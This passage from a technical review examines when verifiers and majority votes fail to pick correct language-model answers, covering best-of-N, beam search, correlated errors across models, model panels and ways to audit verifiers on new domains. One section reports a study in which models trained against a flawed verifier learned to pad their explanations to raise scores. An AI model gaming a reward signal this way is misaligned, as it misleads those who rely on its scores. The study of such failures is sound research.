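The clearest loss is for Llama on MATH, where choosing the answer the ORM scored highest gave 47% accuracy, compared with 57% for the majority vote, a difference of 50 questions out of 500. Even if the ORM had changed the outcome of every question, the standard error of that difference would be only 4.5 points. With the same samples, the PRM raised accuracy to 62%, so the loss came from this ORM rather than best-of-N itself.

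Smaller differences in the table are less reliable. Best-of-N with the PRM scored 61% for Qwen on MATH, three points below the vote. But when Li and colleagues repeated this experiment five times, the result ranged from 61% to 70% and averaged 65%, slightly above the vote.

The MATH questions were sorted into five levels of difficulty in two ways. The first used the success rate of the generator, Qwen2.5-3B, measured with 128 samples. The generator solved level 1 questions in more than 80% of attempts and level 5 questions in at most 10%. The second used the dataset's own difficulty labels.

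| Level | Own success rate: vote, % | ORM, % | PRM, % | Dataset's label: vote, % | ORM, % | PRM, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 98.8 | 99.4 | 88.3 | 93 | 86 | 79 |
| 2 | 98.8 | 92.8 | 71.1 | 80 | 72 | 71 |
| 3 | 80.4 | 69.6 | 78.6 | 76 | 73 | 71 |
| 4 | 49.2 | 58.5 | 53.8 | 61 | 62 | 60 |
| 5 (hardest) | 5.3 | 17.3 | 21.8 | 37 | 38 | 46 |

Best-of-N was mostly less accurate than the majority vote on easy questions and more accurate on the hardest. Almost any verifier would show this pattern when difficulty levels are based on the generator's success rate, because the vote is already usually right on easy questions and usually wrong on hard ones. The dataset's own difficulty labels do not depend on the generator, so they give a fairer test. With those labels, the advantage of best-of-N on hard questions shrinks to nine points for the PRM and one for the ORM, but the losses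 on easy questions remain.

On the easiest questions, where the generator succeeded in at least nine of ten attempts, the candidate the PRM scored highest out of 128 was right only 88.3% of the time. A candidate picked at random would probably have done better, which the sorting alone cannot explain. The PRM's highest scores were therefore less trustworthy here than its average ones. This is the condition under which more samples do harm.

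To see which mistakes scored so highly, Li and colleagues counted how many other samples gave the same answer as the highest-scored wrong solution to each question. For most questions, fewer than five did. They suggest that rare solutions fall outside the verifier's training data, so drawing more samples is enough to gradually shift the distribution. The counts fit this explanation but do not establish it, because if a generator's mistakes are scattered over many answers, the highest-scored mistake will usually have a rare answer even if the scores are random.

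Best-of-N picks a rare wrong answer whenever the verifier scores it highest, while voting gives that answer little weight because few samples reach it. For Llama on MATH, a weighted vote with the same ORM scored 53%, recovering six of the ten points that best-of-N had lost. The weighted vote still trailed the plain vote, so the ORM must also have overrated some fairly common wrong answers. CRISP, a method Li and colleagues developed in response, also adds up scores by answer.

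Raising the sampling temperature has a similar effect to drawing more samples. A higher temperature flattens the generator's probabilities, so it chooses unlikely words more often. With Qwen2.5-3B, best-of-N accuracy fell steadily as the temperature rose, while majority-vote accuracy and coverage stayed stable until the temperature passed about 0.9. Wrong answers also became more scattered, which does little harm to a vote but gives best-of-N more unusual mistakes to choose from.

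The evidence that accuracy falls as $N$ grows is weaker. Li and colleagues found that the selected answer changed from right to wrong more often as they added samples, and more often with a reward model than with voting. But answers also change from wrong to right, and overall accuracy mostly levelled off after about 30 samples. Up to 128 samples, the main harm from the verifier's errors in these experiments was that accuracy did not keep rising with coverage.

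### Search that prunes unfinished solutions

Verifiers can also guide the generator while it is still writing. In *beam search*, the generator proposes several next steps for each unfinished solution, the verifier scores the extended solutions, and the search keeps the few with the highest scores. This can find correct solutions that the generator would rarely complete on its own. But the verifier selects at every step, and a later vote cannot recover a solution that the search has discarded. If each step keeps at least one promising unfinished solution with probability 0.95, the chance that one remains after ten steps is about 0.60.

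*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with plain sampling from the same generator. It used a PRM and an *outcome value model*, which estimates the chance that an unfinished solution will reach the right answer. Both methods produced the same number of finished solutions, but beam search also tried eight next steps for every path it kept.

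One experiment tested unfamiliar difficulty by leaving all level 4 or all level 5 problems out of training and then testing on that level. The table gives the search's coverage minus plain sampling's coverage, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath 7B.

| Verifier | Finished solutions | Level 4, in training | Level 4, left out | Level 5, in training | Level 5, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
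| Outcome value model | 1 | +17.7 | +14.1 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Outcome value model | 32 | −19.3 | −25.8 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| PRM | 1 | +13.5 | +8.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| PRM | 32 | −43.8 | −46.1 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

With a single finished solution, the search beat plain sampling everywhere. With 32 solutions, it fell far behind, and the outcome value model's deficit on level 4 problems grew from 19.3 to 25.8 points when training excluded that level. The PRM's deficit grew by only 2.3 points on level 4 and 1.3 on level 5. The generator was also trained without the missing level, so the verifier may not be responsible for the whole change.

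These figures measure coverage, not the accuracy of a vote. A search concentrates on similar solutions, so its 32 results may include a correct one less often than 32 independent samples do, but a vote among them could still be more accurate. With one finished solution, coverage equals accuracy, and the search improved both. The search's lower coverage at 32 results does limit how often any later selection rule can choose a correct solution.

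Yu and colleagues traced most failures to the verifier. In 77% to 89% of failed searches with the outcome value model, the search had promising paths at some step and discarded them all. A path counted as promising if at least one of 16 continuations from it (four on GSM8K) reached the right answer. Because one lucky continuation was enough, this definition may overstate how many failures the verifier caused.

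A second experiment gives stronger evidence against strict ranking. Yu and colleagues replaced it with a lottery in which higher scores gave only slightly better odds. When choosing eight of 64 candidates, the lottery kept at least one promising path more often than the verifier's top eight did. The improvement was 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on each of the left-out levels. The lottery's choices are more varied, which helps on this measure, but the gain was largest on the problems least familiar to the verifier.

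Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, apply the winner's curse to beam search directly. In their model, one of $n$ candidates is correct and has a true quality $\Delta$ above the rest, and all scores carry independent normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best wrong score is inflated by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$, whereas the single correct candidate gets no such boost on average. The inflation exceeds $\Delta$ once $n$ passes

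$$\hat n = 1+\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

If $\Delta$ is twice $\sigma$, that happens after eight candidates. If $\Delta$ is three times $\sigma$, it happens after 91, so a modest improvement in the verifier allows a much wider search.

Dalal and colleagues expect search to do worse than a single sample beyond $\hat n$, but this does not follow from the model. A random pick from the $n$ candidates is correct with probability $1/n$. The correct candidate has the highest average score, so its chance of coming first is always greater than $1/n$, even beyond $\hat n$, where the highest-scoring wrong candidate outscores it on average.

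Dalal and colleagues tested beams of one to four paths on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. When they scored paths by perplexity, a measure of how surprising the generator finds its own text, the widest beam lowered Llama's accuracy from 59.7% to 54.3% and Mistral's from 42.4% to 38.5%. Both declines are less than two combined standard errors. With a trained PRM, the widest beam improved all three generators by 3.4 to 8.9 points. They therefore saw no decline with a learned verifier, but they tested only narrow beams.

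Fadeeva and colleagues increased the number of paths and the number of candidate steps per path together, from one to eight, on 100 questions from each of three datasets. On MATH, which was in-domain for their mathematics process reward model, beam search stayed competitive. When beam search ranked paths by the product of their step scores, accuracy began to fall at about five paths on OlympiadBench and about three on science questions.

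The results below, from the full datasets, show how large the damage can be. They are percentages averaged over five repetitions, with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the generator. Beam search used five paths with five candidate steps each.

| Method | MATH | OlympiadBench | Science | Commonsense | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 70.6 | 33.6 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 44.2 |
| Plain vote, 25 samples | 76.5 | 38.7 | 63.4 | 46.6 | 56.0 |
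| Weighted vote, 25 samples | 80.5 | 43.6 | 67.0 | 49.8 | 56.2 |
| Beam search by step scores, best path | 77.4 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 31.1 | 38.0 |
| Beam search by step scores, vote among paths | 78.4 | 41.1 | 62.1 | 46.7 | 56.6 |
| Beam search by predicted success, best path | 80.1 | 43.8 | 64.8 | 49.9 | 55.0 |

On science questions, beam search guided by a PRM's step scores was 11 points less accurate than a single unchecked sample, although the same PRM improved on the plain majority vote when it only weighted the votes. Much of the lost accuracy came from how the final answer was chosen rather than from pruning. Returning the most common answer among the surviving paths, instead of the highest-scored path's answer, raised accuracy from 44.8% to 62.1%, close to the plain vote.

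The kind of score mattered as much. A step that restates the problem is correct and can score highly without bringing the solution any closer, so a search for the highest step scores can favour paths that make no progress. Consistent with this, beam search generated about 19,800 tokens (short fragments of text) per question when guided by step scores, compared with 12,300 when guided by a second model that predicted whether each path would eventually succeed. With those predictions, beam search roughly matched or beat the plain vote on all five datasets, even though the second model was also trained only on mathematics.

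## When the majority vote is the less reliable signal

Using a majority vote instead of a verifier avoids the verifier's errors but not the generator's. When the generator gives one wrong answer more often than the right one, a single unchecked sample is more likely to be right than a vote over many samples.

### Samples that share mistakes

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measures how often a majority vote does worse than a single sample on GPQA questions. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each of the 198 questions at least 64 times. Voting over 64 samples lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on other questions were larger than these losses. A vote can lose at most 10 points on a question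 that a model gets right in 10% of attempts, but it can gain up to 60 on one that the model gets right in 40%.

Agreement among the samples did not show which majority answers could be trusted. On the questions with the highest agreement, the majority answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Repeating the experiment may not expose the error either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, different people ran GPT-4.1 on overlapping sets of GPQA questions. On 28% of the questions, at least 80% of the samples in every run agreed on one answer and at most 30% were right.

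Liu measured the correlation between the errors of two attempts across many questions. At a correlation of 1, the attempts always succeed or fail together, so a second attempt adds nothing. Averaged over five benchmarks, the correlation was 0.68 for repeated samples from one model, 0.52 for different models in the Qwen family, and 0.47 for models from different families.

A standard formula converts a correlation into an effective number of independent votes. For $N$ votes with average correlation $\rho$, it is

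$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 among nine language models judging the same items, which makes them worth 2.18 independent votes. At Liu's correlation of 0.68, eight samples from one model are worth 1.39 independent votes, 32 are worth 1.45, and no number is worth more than 1.47. Four models from different families are worth 1.66.

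The formula is only a rough guide because it describes how much votes vary, not whether the leading answer is right. But it fits Liu's finding that self-consistency levels off at about eight samples. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a vote over 32 samples from Qwen3-235B got 13 right, while a panel of four models that each answered once got 21 right.

Reasoning before answering makes a model's remaining errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, keeping each model's weights the same. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match on all five benchmarks for both models. For the smaller model on MATH-500, the probability of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51. But reasoning also cut the average share of questions on which fewer than half the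 samples were right from 36.9% to 13.6%. The two effects roughly cancelled out on MATH-500, where a vote over eight samples achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement over a single sample in either mode.

### Votes among different models

If a majority vote fails because one model repeats the same mistake, a system can poll several models instead. In *cross-model consensus*, several independently trained models form a panel, and each solves the question once without seeing the candidates or the other models' work. The system then returns the candidate whose answer was reached by the most panel members. This method needs no reward model or labels, but each panel member has to write a full solution.

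Liu applied this rule to the same 12 candidates per question that the four mathematics verifiers had scored, and it beat all four on MATH-500 and GPQA. It also beat self-consistency by 1.4 points on MATH-500, 2.6 on GPQA, 7.2 on OlympiadBench and 20 (six problems) on AIME 2024.

Some of that gain could come from adding better models rather than different ones. As a control, Liu compared panels of distinct models with panels made by resampling each of those models in turn, which keeps average accuracy the same. The distinct models did better by 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024, but by only −0.8 to 3.6 points on AIME 2025 and GPQA. The clearest evidence that diversity itself helps therefore comes from AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. Mixing model families also didn't always make errors less correlated, since the Qwen models had less correlated errors than the mixed panel on three of the five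 benchmarks.

Other measurements also give reason to doubt a majority vote. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that language-model judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same provider. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, so polling better models may bring less diversity.

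Lower correlation also does less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged whether fixed claims were true. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, both accept the same false claim with probability

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each have a 20% error rate, reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the probability that both are wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. The benefit disappears if the less correlated pair has error rates of 23%. Gorbett and colleagues observed the same reduction in correlation when they paired models from different families and read each verdict from the model's internal activity. The rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second way of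 reading the verdicts, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

A panel can also do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, let a stronger model overrule a weaker one's vote on competition mathematics. When the weaker model was the least accurate of the three they tested, the combination always scored below a plain vote over the stronger model's eight answers. Liu accepts that a vote does not beat the strongest member of a very unequal panel, but argues that people seldom know in advance which member is strongest. When they do know, sampling that model is the better choice.

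### The error floor of a panel

Sometimes every member of a panel gives the same wrong answer, and no rule based on agreement can detect it. Liu calls the share of questions where this happens the *shared-error floor* and derives it from a simple model. Questions vary in difficulty, and the $M$ panel members have average accuracy $a$ and error correlation $\rho$. A member that errs gives one particular, shared wrong answer with probability $s$. Then

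$$\text{Floor}=s^M\prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j},\qquad k=\frac1\rho-1$$

Each factor in the product is the chance that one more member errs when $j$ members have already erred. The factors grow with $j$ because each error is evidence that the question is hard. The term $s^M$ is the chance that all the errors are the same.

On GPQA, Liu measured $\rho=0.46$ and $s=0.49$ for a panel of four. If we assume an average accuracy of 35%, $k$ is 1.17 and the four factors are 0.65, 0.81, 0.87 and 0.90, so all four members err on 41% of questions. Multiplying by $0.49^4=0.058$ gives a floor of 2.4%. With independent errors, all four would err on only 18% of questions, and the floor would be 1.0%. The panel was unanimously wrong on six of the 198 questions, or 3.0%. A version of the formula that allows for several shared wrong answers also predicts 3.0%.

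The six errors behind the 3% floor are a large share of the unanimous votes on GPQA, where the panel agreed fully on only about 26 questions. That leaves 20 right answers, or 77%, with a 95% interval of roughly 58% to 89%. Liu found that two of the six answers were correct but worded differently from the reference, and counting them as right raises the figure to 85%. On MATH-500, the panel was unanimous on 85% of questions and right on 99.5% of those.

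The other four errors had recognisable causes. In one, all the models gave an energy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the reference answer gave the same quantity in another unit, as 11.44 kilojoules per gram. In another, all four models miscounted a particle's revolutions in an accelerator in the same way and got 2,500 instead of 3,536. A verifier prone to the same errors would probably accept these solutions too.

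More generally, Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that any rule that returns one of the panel's answers has an accuracy of at most $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. The panel's equivalent of coverage is $1-\beta$. Chen also proves that pairwise correlations do not determine $\beta$.

A majority vote can be good or terrible even when the average correlation between the models' errors is low. Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions, each is wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. If the number of wrong models is always zero or two, they never all fail together, but the majority is right on only 25% of questions. If the number is always one or three, they all fail on 25% of questions, and the majority is right on the other 75%.

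Chen found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems (5.2%), whereas a standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. On GPQA questions without answer options, every model failed on the same 12.7%.

### When correct answers are in the minority

A verifier is most useful when correct answers are present but outnumbered. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* separates these questions from the rest. Its verifier is a copy of the generator, retrained to reconstruct a solution's reasoning from the question and the final answer. It scores each solution by the average log-probability it assigns to the reasoning the generator wrote. The questions came from GSM8K and Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining four numbers into an expression that equals a target. Each question had both right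 and wrong solutions among 32 samples.

| Questions | Verifier, % | Plain vote, % | Random sample, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, correct majority (2,096) | 99.5 | 99.1 | 81.6 |
| Countdown, correct minority (1,387) | 92.9 | 38.8 | 19.6 |
| GSM8K, correct majority (331) | 92.7 | 99.7 | 84.8 |
| GSM8K, correct minority (141) | 38.3 | 19.3 | 21.7 |

The vote still got some of the minority questions right, since a correct answer can be the most common one without a majority. On the GSM8K minority questions, the vote did slightly worse than a random sample, and the verifier was right twice as often. The large gains on Countdown matter less in practice, because a program can check a Countdown answer by doing the arithmetic.

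The GSM8K figures also show what those rescues cost. The verifier got about 27 more questions right than the vote in the minority group and about 23 fewer in the majority group, so overall it was hardly better. If $m$ is the share of questions with a correct minority, $g$ the verifier's gain there and $l$ its loss on the others, the verifier wins overall when

$$m>\frac{l}{g+l}$$

On GSM8K, the gain was 19 points and the loss 7, so the threshold is 27%, and the actual share was 30%. This share tends to be larger when the questions are harder for the generator, which favours the verifier.

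Methods that compare the reasoning behind rival answers can have a much lower threshold. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested one such method on answers from several language-model agents. On GSM8K, the method recovered the right answer in 65.35% of the cases where the majority was wrong but a minority was right, and it kept 97.28% of correct majorities, which gives a threshold of 4%. On AMC, a smaller set of competition problems, it recovered 81.82% and kept 91.67%, for a threshold of 9%. In *PoTRE* (2026), a model that read all the agents' reasoning recovered 22% to 41% of outvoted correct answers.

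None of these methods can select an answer that isn't among the samples. Ma and Zhang drew 16 samples per question from three open reasoning models, and when the vote was wrong, the samples included a correct answer only 43% of the time. The other 57% of cases need new answers. Ma and Zhang had each model write eight programs to solve the question and replaced the vote only if at least six programs agreed on a different answer. This corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 cases and overturned no correct ones. Eight more written solutions from the same model hardly ever overturned the vote, even when it was wrong.

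### Voting on a model's own judgments

Developers also try to make a verifier more reliable by sampling several judgments of one solution and taking the majority vote. This works only if most of the judgments are right. If each of seven independent judgments has a 40% chance of being right, the majority has only a 29% chance.

In *Beyond the Answer Key*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) had language models check worked solutions to simple linear equations. They left the equations unchanged but altered the solutions with unusual steps, such as multiplying both sides by 2 before collecting terms. When asked whether the final answer satisfied the equation, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B was correct for 76.3% of the altered solutions with a single judgment, but for only 32.0% with a majority vote over seven sampled judgments. On solutions in the usual form, voting lowered accuracy from 97.7% to 85.8%.

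Voting may not explain the whole drop, because the single judgment came from deterministic decoding while the seven came from random sampling. A consistent bias towards rejecting unusual solutions doesn't fit all the figures. It should have helped on solutions with wrong final answers, but accuracy fell there too, from 88.6% to 44.7%. The scoring counted malformed responses as errors, which may have contributed to the drop.

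Whether voting helped or hurt also depended on the model's training. After fine-tuning on altered solutions, Qwen3-14B located the first wrong step, or correctly reported that there was none, in 44.9% of them with one judgment and 81.7% with a vote. Averaging many written checks from a generative verifier has the same limitation as voting, because it removes random errors but not errors that most of the checks share.

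### Answers that cannot be matched

Where final answers cannot be matched, a verifier can still score each response, but voting needs a substitute for matching. For programs, the usual one is to compare behaviour. Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, run every candidate program on $K$ test inputs, without knowing the right outputs, and discard any that fail to run properly. If program $i$ produces output $o_{i,k}$ on input $k$, its score is

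$$S_i=\sum_{j\neq i}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[o_{i,k}=o_{j,k}]$$

The program with the highest score is selected. Two programs that differ on one rare input still raise each other's scores by agreeing on all the others, whereas a vote that required identical behaviour would count them as different answers.

Voting on the programs' behaviour raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, from 30.8% for a single program to 41.2% with 64 programs per problem from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. At least one of the 64 programs was correct on 48.9% of problems, so the vote captured more than half of the possible gain. However, the test inputs came from the benchmark, and a deployed system would often have to generate its own. Launer and colleagues also found substantial agreement among incorrect programs, so shared mistakes remain a problem when comparing behaviour.

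Liu applied the same idea across four models on HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming tasks. On 147 tasks, all four models' programs gave identical outputs on about 25 inputs, and 95.2% of the agreed programs passed the benchmark's tests. On the 17 tasks where the outputs differed, the program with the most common behaviour passed 52.9% of the time. Overall, the chosen program passed on 90.9% of tasks, compared with 93.3% for the best single model.

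Summaries and other free text have no outputs to compare. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) describes two substitutes. One asks a language model to pick the response most consistent with the others, so the vote again depends on a model's judgment, which it was meant to avoid. The other converts each response into a vector that represents its meaning and favours the response most similar to the rest. On LiveCodeBench, a vote of this kind did worse than comparing what the programs did. Similar responses can also differ in an important detail. For example, two medical summaries may be nearly identical except for the dose.

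## Detecting that a verifier has become unreliable

The verifier and the vote can both fail, so a developer who applies a system to new material needs evidence about which one is failing there. Labelled questions give the most direct evidence. Signals that need no labels are easier to collect and can cover every question, but each measures something other than correctness, such as unfamiliarity, difficulty or agreement.

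### Auditing the verifier on labelled questions

An audit starts with questions from the new domain that have known answers. The deployed generator writes the usual number of candidates for each question, the verifier scores them, and the developer compares the answers that each selection rule returns. The audit has to use the deployed generator because another model's mistakes may be easier or harder to spot.

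The most useful results are the number of questions that the verifier gets right and the majority vote gets wrong, and the number for which the reverse is true, because the difference between them determines how much the verifier adds to accuracy. Repeating the comparison with fewer candidates per question shows whether accuracy falls as the number of candidates grows, and it needs no further labels. AUROC computed among candidates for the same question, rather than pooled across questions, shows whether the verifier's scores contain information that helps choose between them.

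A small audit leaves the AUROC very uncertain. For $n_1$ correct and $n_0$ wrong solutions, each to a different question, a standard approximation for the standard error of an AUROC of $A$ is

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{A(1-A)+(n_1-1)\left(\frac{A}{2-A}-A^2\right)+(n_0-1)\left(\frac{2A^2}{1+A}-A^2\right)}{n_1 n_0}$$

With 25 correct and 25 wrong solutions, an AUROC of 0.6 has a standard error of 0.08, so the audit cannot show that the verifier beats chance. Each solution also answers a different question, so the audit cannot measure how well the verifier ranks solutions to the same question.

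With several candidates per question, the developer can compute an AUROC for each question and average them. The standard error is then the standard deviation of these AUROCs divided by the square root of the number of questions. On the mathematics problems in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, the AUROC averaged 0.597 and was at most 0.443 on a quarter of the problems, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.23. The table below assumes 0.25. An AUROC requires both right and wrong candidates, and the table assumes that only half of the questions have both. On GPQA, at most 105 of the 198 questions that Liu used could have both, because the others had no correct candidate.

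| Labelled questions | Candidates per question | Standard error | 95% interval around 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | One | 0.080 | 0.44 to 0.76 |
| 200 | One | 0.040 | 0.52 to 0.68 |
| 50 | Several | 0.050 | 0.50 to 0.70 |
| 200 | Several | 0.025 | 0.55 to 0.65 |

A developer can compare the verifier with the majority vote using fewer labels by labelling only questions where the two return different answers. Where they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so a label doesn't affect the comparison. Suppose they disagree on 20% of a large unlabelled set, and the developer labels 50 of the disagreements. The vote is right on 20, the verifier on 10 and neither on 20. The verifier gets 10 fewer of the 50 right, which puts its accuracy over all questions 4.0 percentage points below the vote's, with a standard error of 2.2 points. Randomly chosen questions would require about 250 labels for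 the same precision.

Labels from the old domain can also help. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests whether realistic changes to the text reduce a reward model's confidence in known preferences, and reports both statistical significance and effect size. Such a test covers only the changes the tester thought of, and it assumes that the better response is still better after the change.

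### A cutoff for AUROC

In the comparison of four mathematics verifiers, Liu used a verifier's scores only if their pooled AUROC was at least 0.6, and otherwise returned the self-consistency answer. ThinkPRM failed this gate on GPQA, with an AUROC of 0.57 in the main text and 0.556 in the detailed results. Returning to self-consistency raised its accuracy there from 26.8% to 33.3%. The other 15 combinations of verifier and benchmark passed. Each cell below gives the AUROC, then the change in the number of questions answered correctly when best-of-12 replaces the vote with no gate applied.

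| Verifier | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.83, −12 | 0.77, −1 | 0.77, 0 | 0.61, −8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 0.86, −3 | 0.90, +4 | 0.88, 0 | 0.60, −2 |
| AceMath-72B | 0.78, +2 | 0.99, +6 | 0.98, +1 | 0.69, −6 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 0.74, −8 | 0.81, −1 | 0.80, +1 | 0.56, −13 |

Of the 15 combinations that passed the AUROC cutoff of 0.6, eight did worse than the vote, two did equally well and five did better. A higher cutoff would not have separated them cleanly. On MATH-500, the 7B PRM got 12 fewer questions right than the vote with an AUROC of 0.83, while AceMath got two more right with 0.78. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance. A more basic problem with a fixed cutoff is that the AUROC a verifier needs depends on how often the vote is already right, which was 95% of the time on MATH-500. A cutoff of 0.6 can catch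 nearly useless scores, but passing it is no evidence that the verifier beats the vote.

Liu used the gate only to make the comparison fair to the verifiers, and the AUROC values appear to come from the same candidates as the accuracies. A deployed system would have to estimate AUROC from a separate sample. Three of the four values on GPQA are within 0.05 of the cutoff. Assuming about 30% of the candidates were right, the standard error of ThinkPRM's AUROC is 0.013 if the 12 candidates for each question are treated as independent, and 0.045 if they are treated as a single observation. A new sample could easily put the two Qwen PRMs, at 0.60 and 0.61, on the other side of the cutoff.

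### Ranking errors and average errors

An audit that instead measures how far the scores are from the truth on average can point to the wrong verifier. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained language models against deliberately flawed verifiers on a task where a program can compute the true quality of every response. The models had to name the features that decided whether a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request.

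Before training, the researchers had each verifier score explanations constructed to have a known quality, such as complete, partial and padded ones. From these scores they computed the *selection error*, the probability that the verifier gives the worse of two explanations the higher score, with ties counting as half. When solutions are either right or wrong, the selection error is one minus the AUROC.

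One verifier, which was missing a rule, scored explanations 0.083 too low on average but had a selection error of 0.066. Another rewarded explanations for naming the right features but didn't penalize them for adding irrelevant ones. Its scores were 0.052 too high on average, but its selection error was 0.193. Models trained against the first verifier reached a true quality of 0.875 and 0.840 in two runs, close to the average of 0.871 with an exact verifier. The model trained against the second fell from 0.731 to 0.692 because it learned to pad its explanations. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that selection error, unlike reward accuracy, predicted the kind of failure.

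These results concern training, in which a model can adapt to a verifier's weaknesses over many steps. The generator cannot adapt this way in best-of-N, but best-of-N also depends on ranking, so a constant error has no effect. The models had about 4 billion parameters, and the amount of damage differed considerably in a second implementation. A developer with no labelled samples from a new domain can also use constructed examples, though a generator's own mistakes may be harder to spot than constructed ones.

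### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A shift detector needs no correct answers, because it only estimates whether an input resembles the training data. LeVine and colleagues adapted the *energy score*, a method from image classification, to their summary-scoring reward model. For a prompt with two responses that receive raw scores $L_0$ and $L_1$, the energy is

$$E=-\log\left(e^{L_0}+e^{L_1}\right)$$

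High raw scores give a low energy, which the detector treats as a sign of familiar material. When the researchers used the detector to distinguish translated inputs from the English originals, its AUROC was 63% with only the prompt translated, 73% with only the responses translated and 77% with both. A threshold that caught 95% of the translated inputs also flagged 60% to 72% of the English ones. If one input in ten were unfamiliar, only 13% to 15% of the flagged inputs would be unfamiliar.

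The energy score can be computed from the verifier's scores alone, but it doesn't separate familiarity from quality. Two poor responses to a familiar prompt both get low scores and so look unfamiliar. A wrong solution with a very high score looks familiar, although this is the most dangerous kind of error for best-of-N. Unfamiliar material doesn't always make a verifier useless. The summary model was still right 64% of the time when everything was translated, and some mathematics PRMs improved the vote on science questions. A flag is therefore a better reason to run an audit than to discard the scores.

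Detectors can also use the verifier's internal activity. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to detect when small changes to a response, such as an added reviewer's note, make a reward model's preference unstable. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In a test on one reward model, with kinds of changes that were absent from the detector's calibration data, detection from the raw activity was close to chance, while detection from the sparse features was much better. The method requires access to the verifier's internals and calibration examples of each kind of instability.

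In their survey, Liu and colleagues recommend tracking the distribution of scores and the share of responses that a verifier rejects. This takes little work, but a change can have more than one cause. Suppose a generator is right 40% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of its correct solutions and 20% of its wrong ones. The verifier then accepts 48% of all solutions. If a shift changes those rates to 60% and 55%, the verifier accepts 57%. But it would also accept 57% if its original rates held and the generator's accuracy rose to 53%. Only the first change is a reason to rely less on the verifier, and one verifier's acceptance rate is not enough to distinguish the two.

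### Uncertainty estimates for PRMs

Some PRMs output an estimate of how uncertain each score is. Park and colleagues replaced the output layer of a PRM so that it predicts several quantiles of the generator's probability of success from a given point, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. A low 10th percentile means success may be unlikely even if the median is high. They trained the new layer on 500 questions from MATH by having the generator complete partial solutions many times and counting the correct results. The method needs labels, but not from the new domain.

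On AIME problems, which were outside the training distribution, the calibration error for Qwen2.5-Math-7B's solutions fell from 0.355 to 0.098. Standard methods that adjust all scores in the same way did less well because the size of the error varied from question to question. However, a very low calibration error on AIME can be misleading. Llama-3.2-1B succeeded in only 0.4% of its attempts, so a PRM that always predicted failure would be almost perfectly calibrated but unable to rank candidates.

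Park and colleagues used the lower bound to decide how many samples to draw. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the number needed for at least one success with probability $C$ is

$$N=\frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

rounded up. For a 99% chance, that is 7 samples when $p=0.5$ and 90 when $p=0.05$. The original PRM was so optimistic that this rule allowed only about one sample per question. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B then scored 22.8%, compared with 47.6% for best-of-64. With the calibrated lower bound, it used 41 samples on average and scored 46.2%.

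The lower bound thus detects questions on which the generator will probably fail, not verifiers that rank candidates badly. Park and colleagues used the original PRM, not the calibrated one, for the final ranking. Their theoretical guarantee comes from conformal prediction, which assumes that new questions resemble the validation questions. A distribution shift breaks that assumption.

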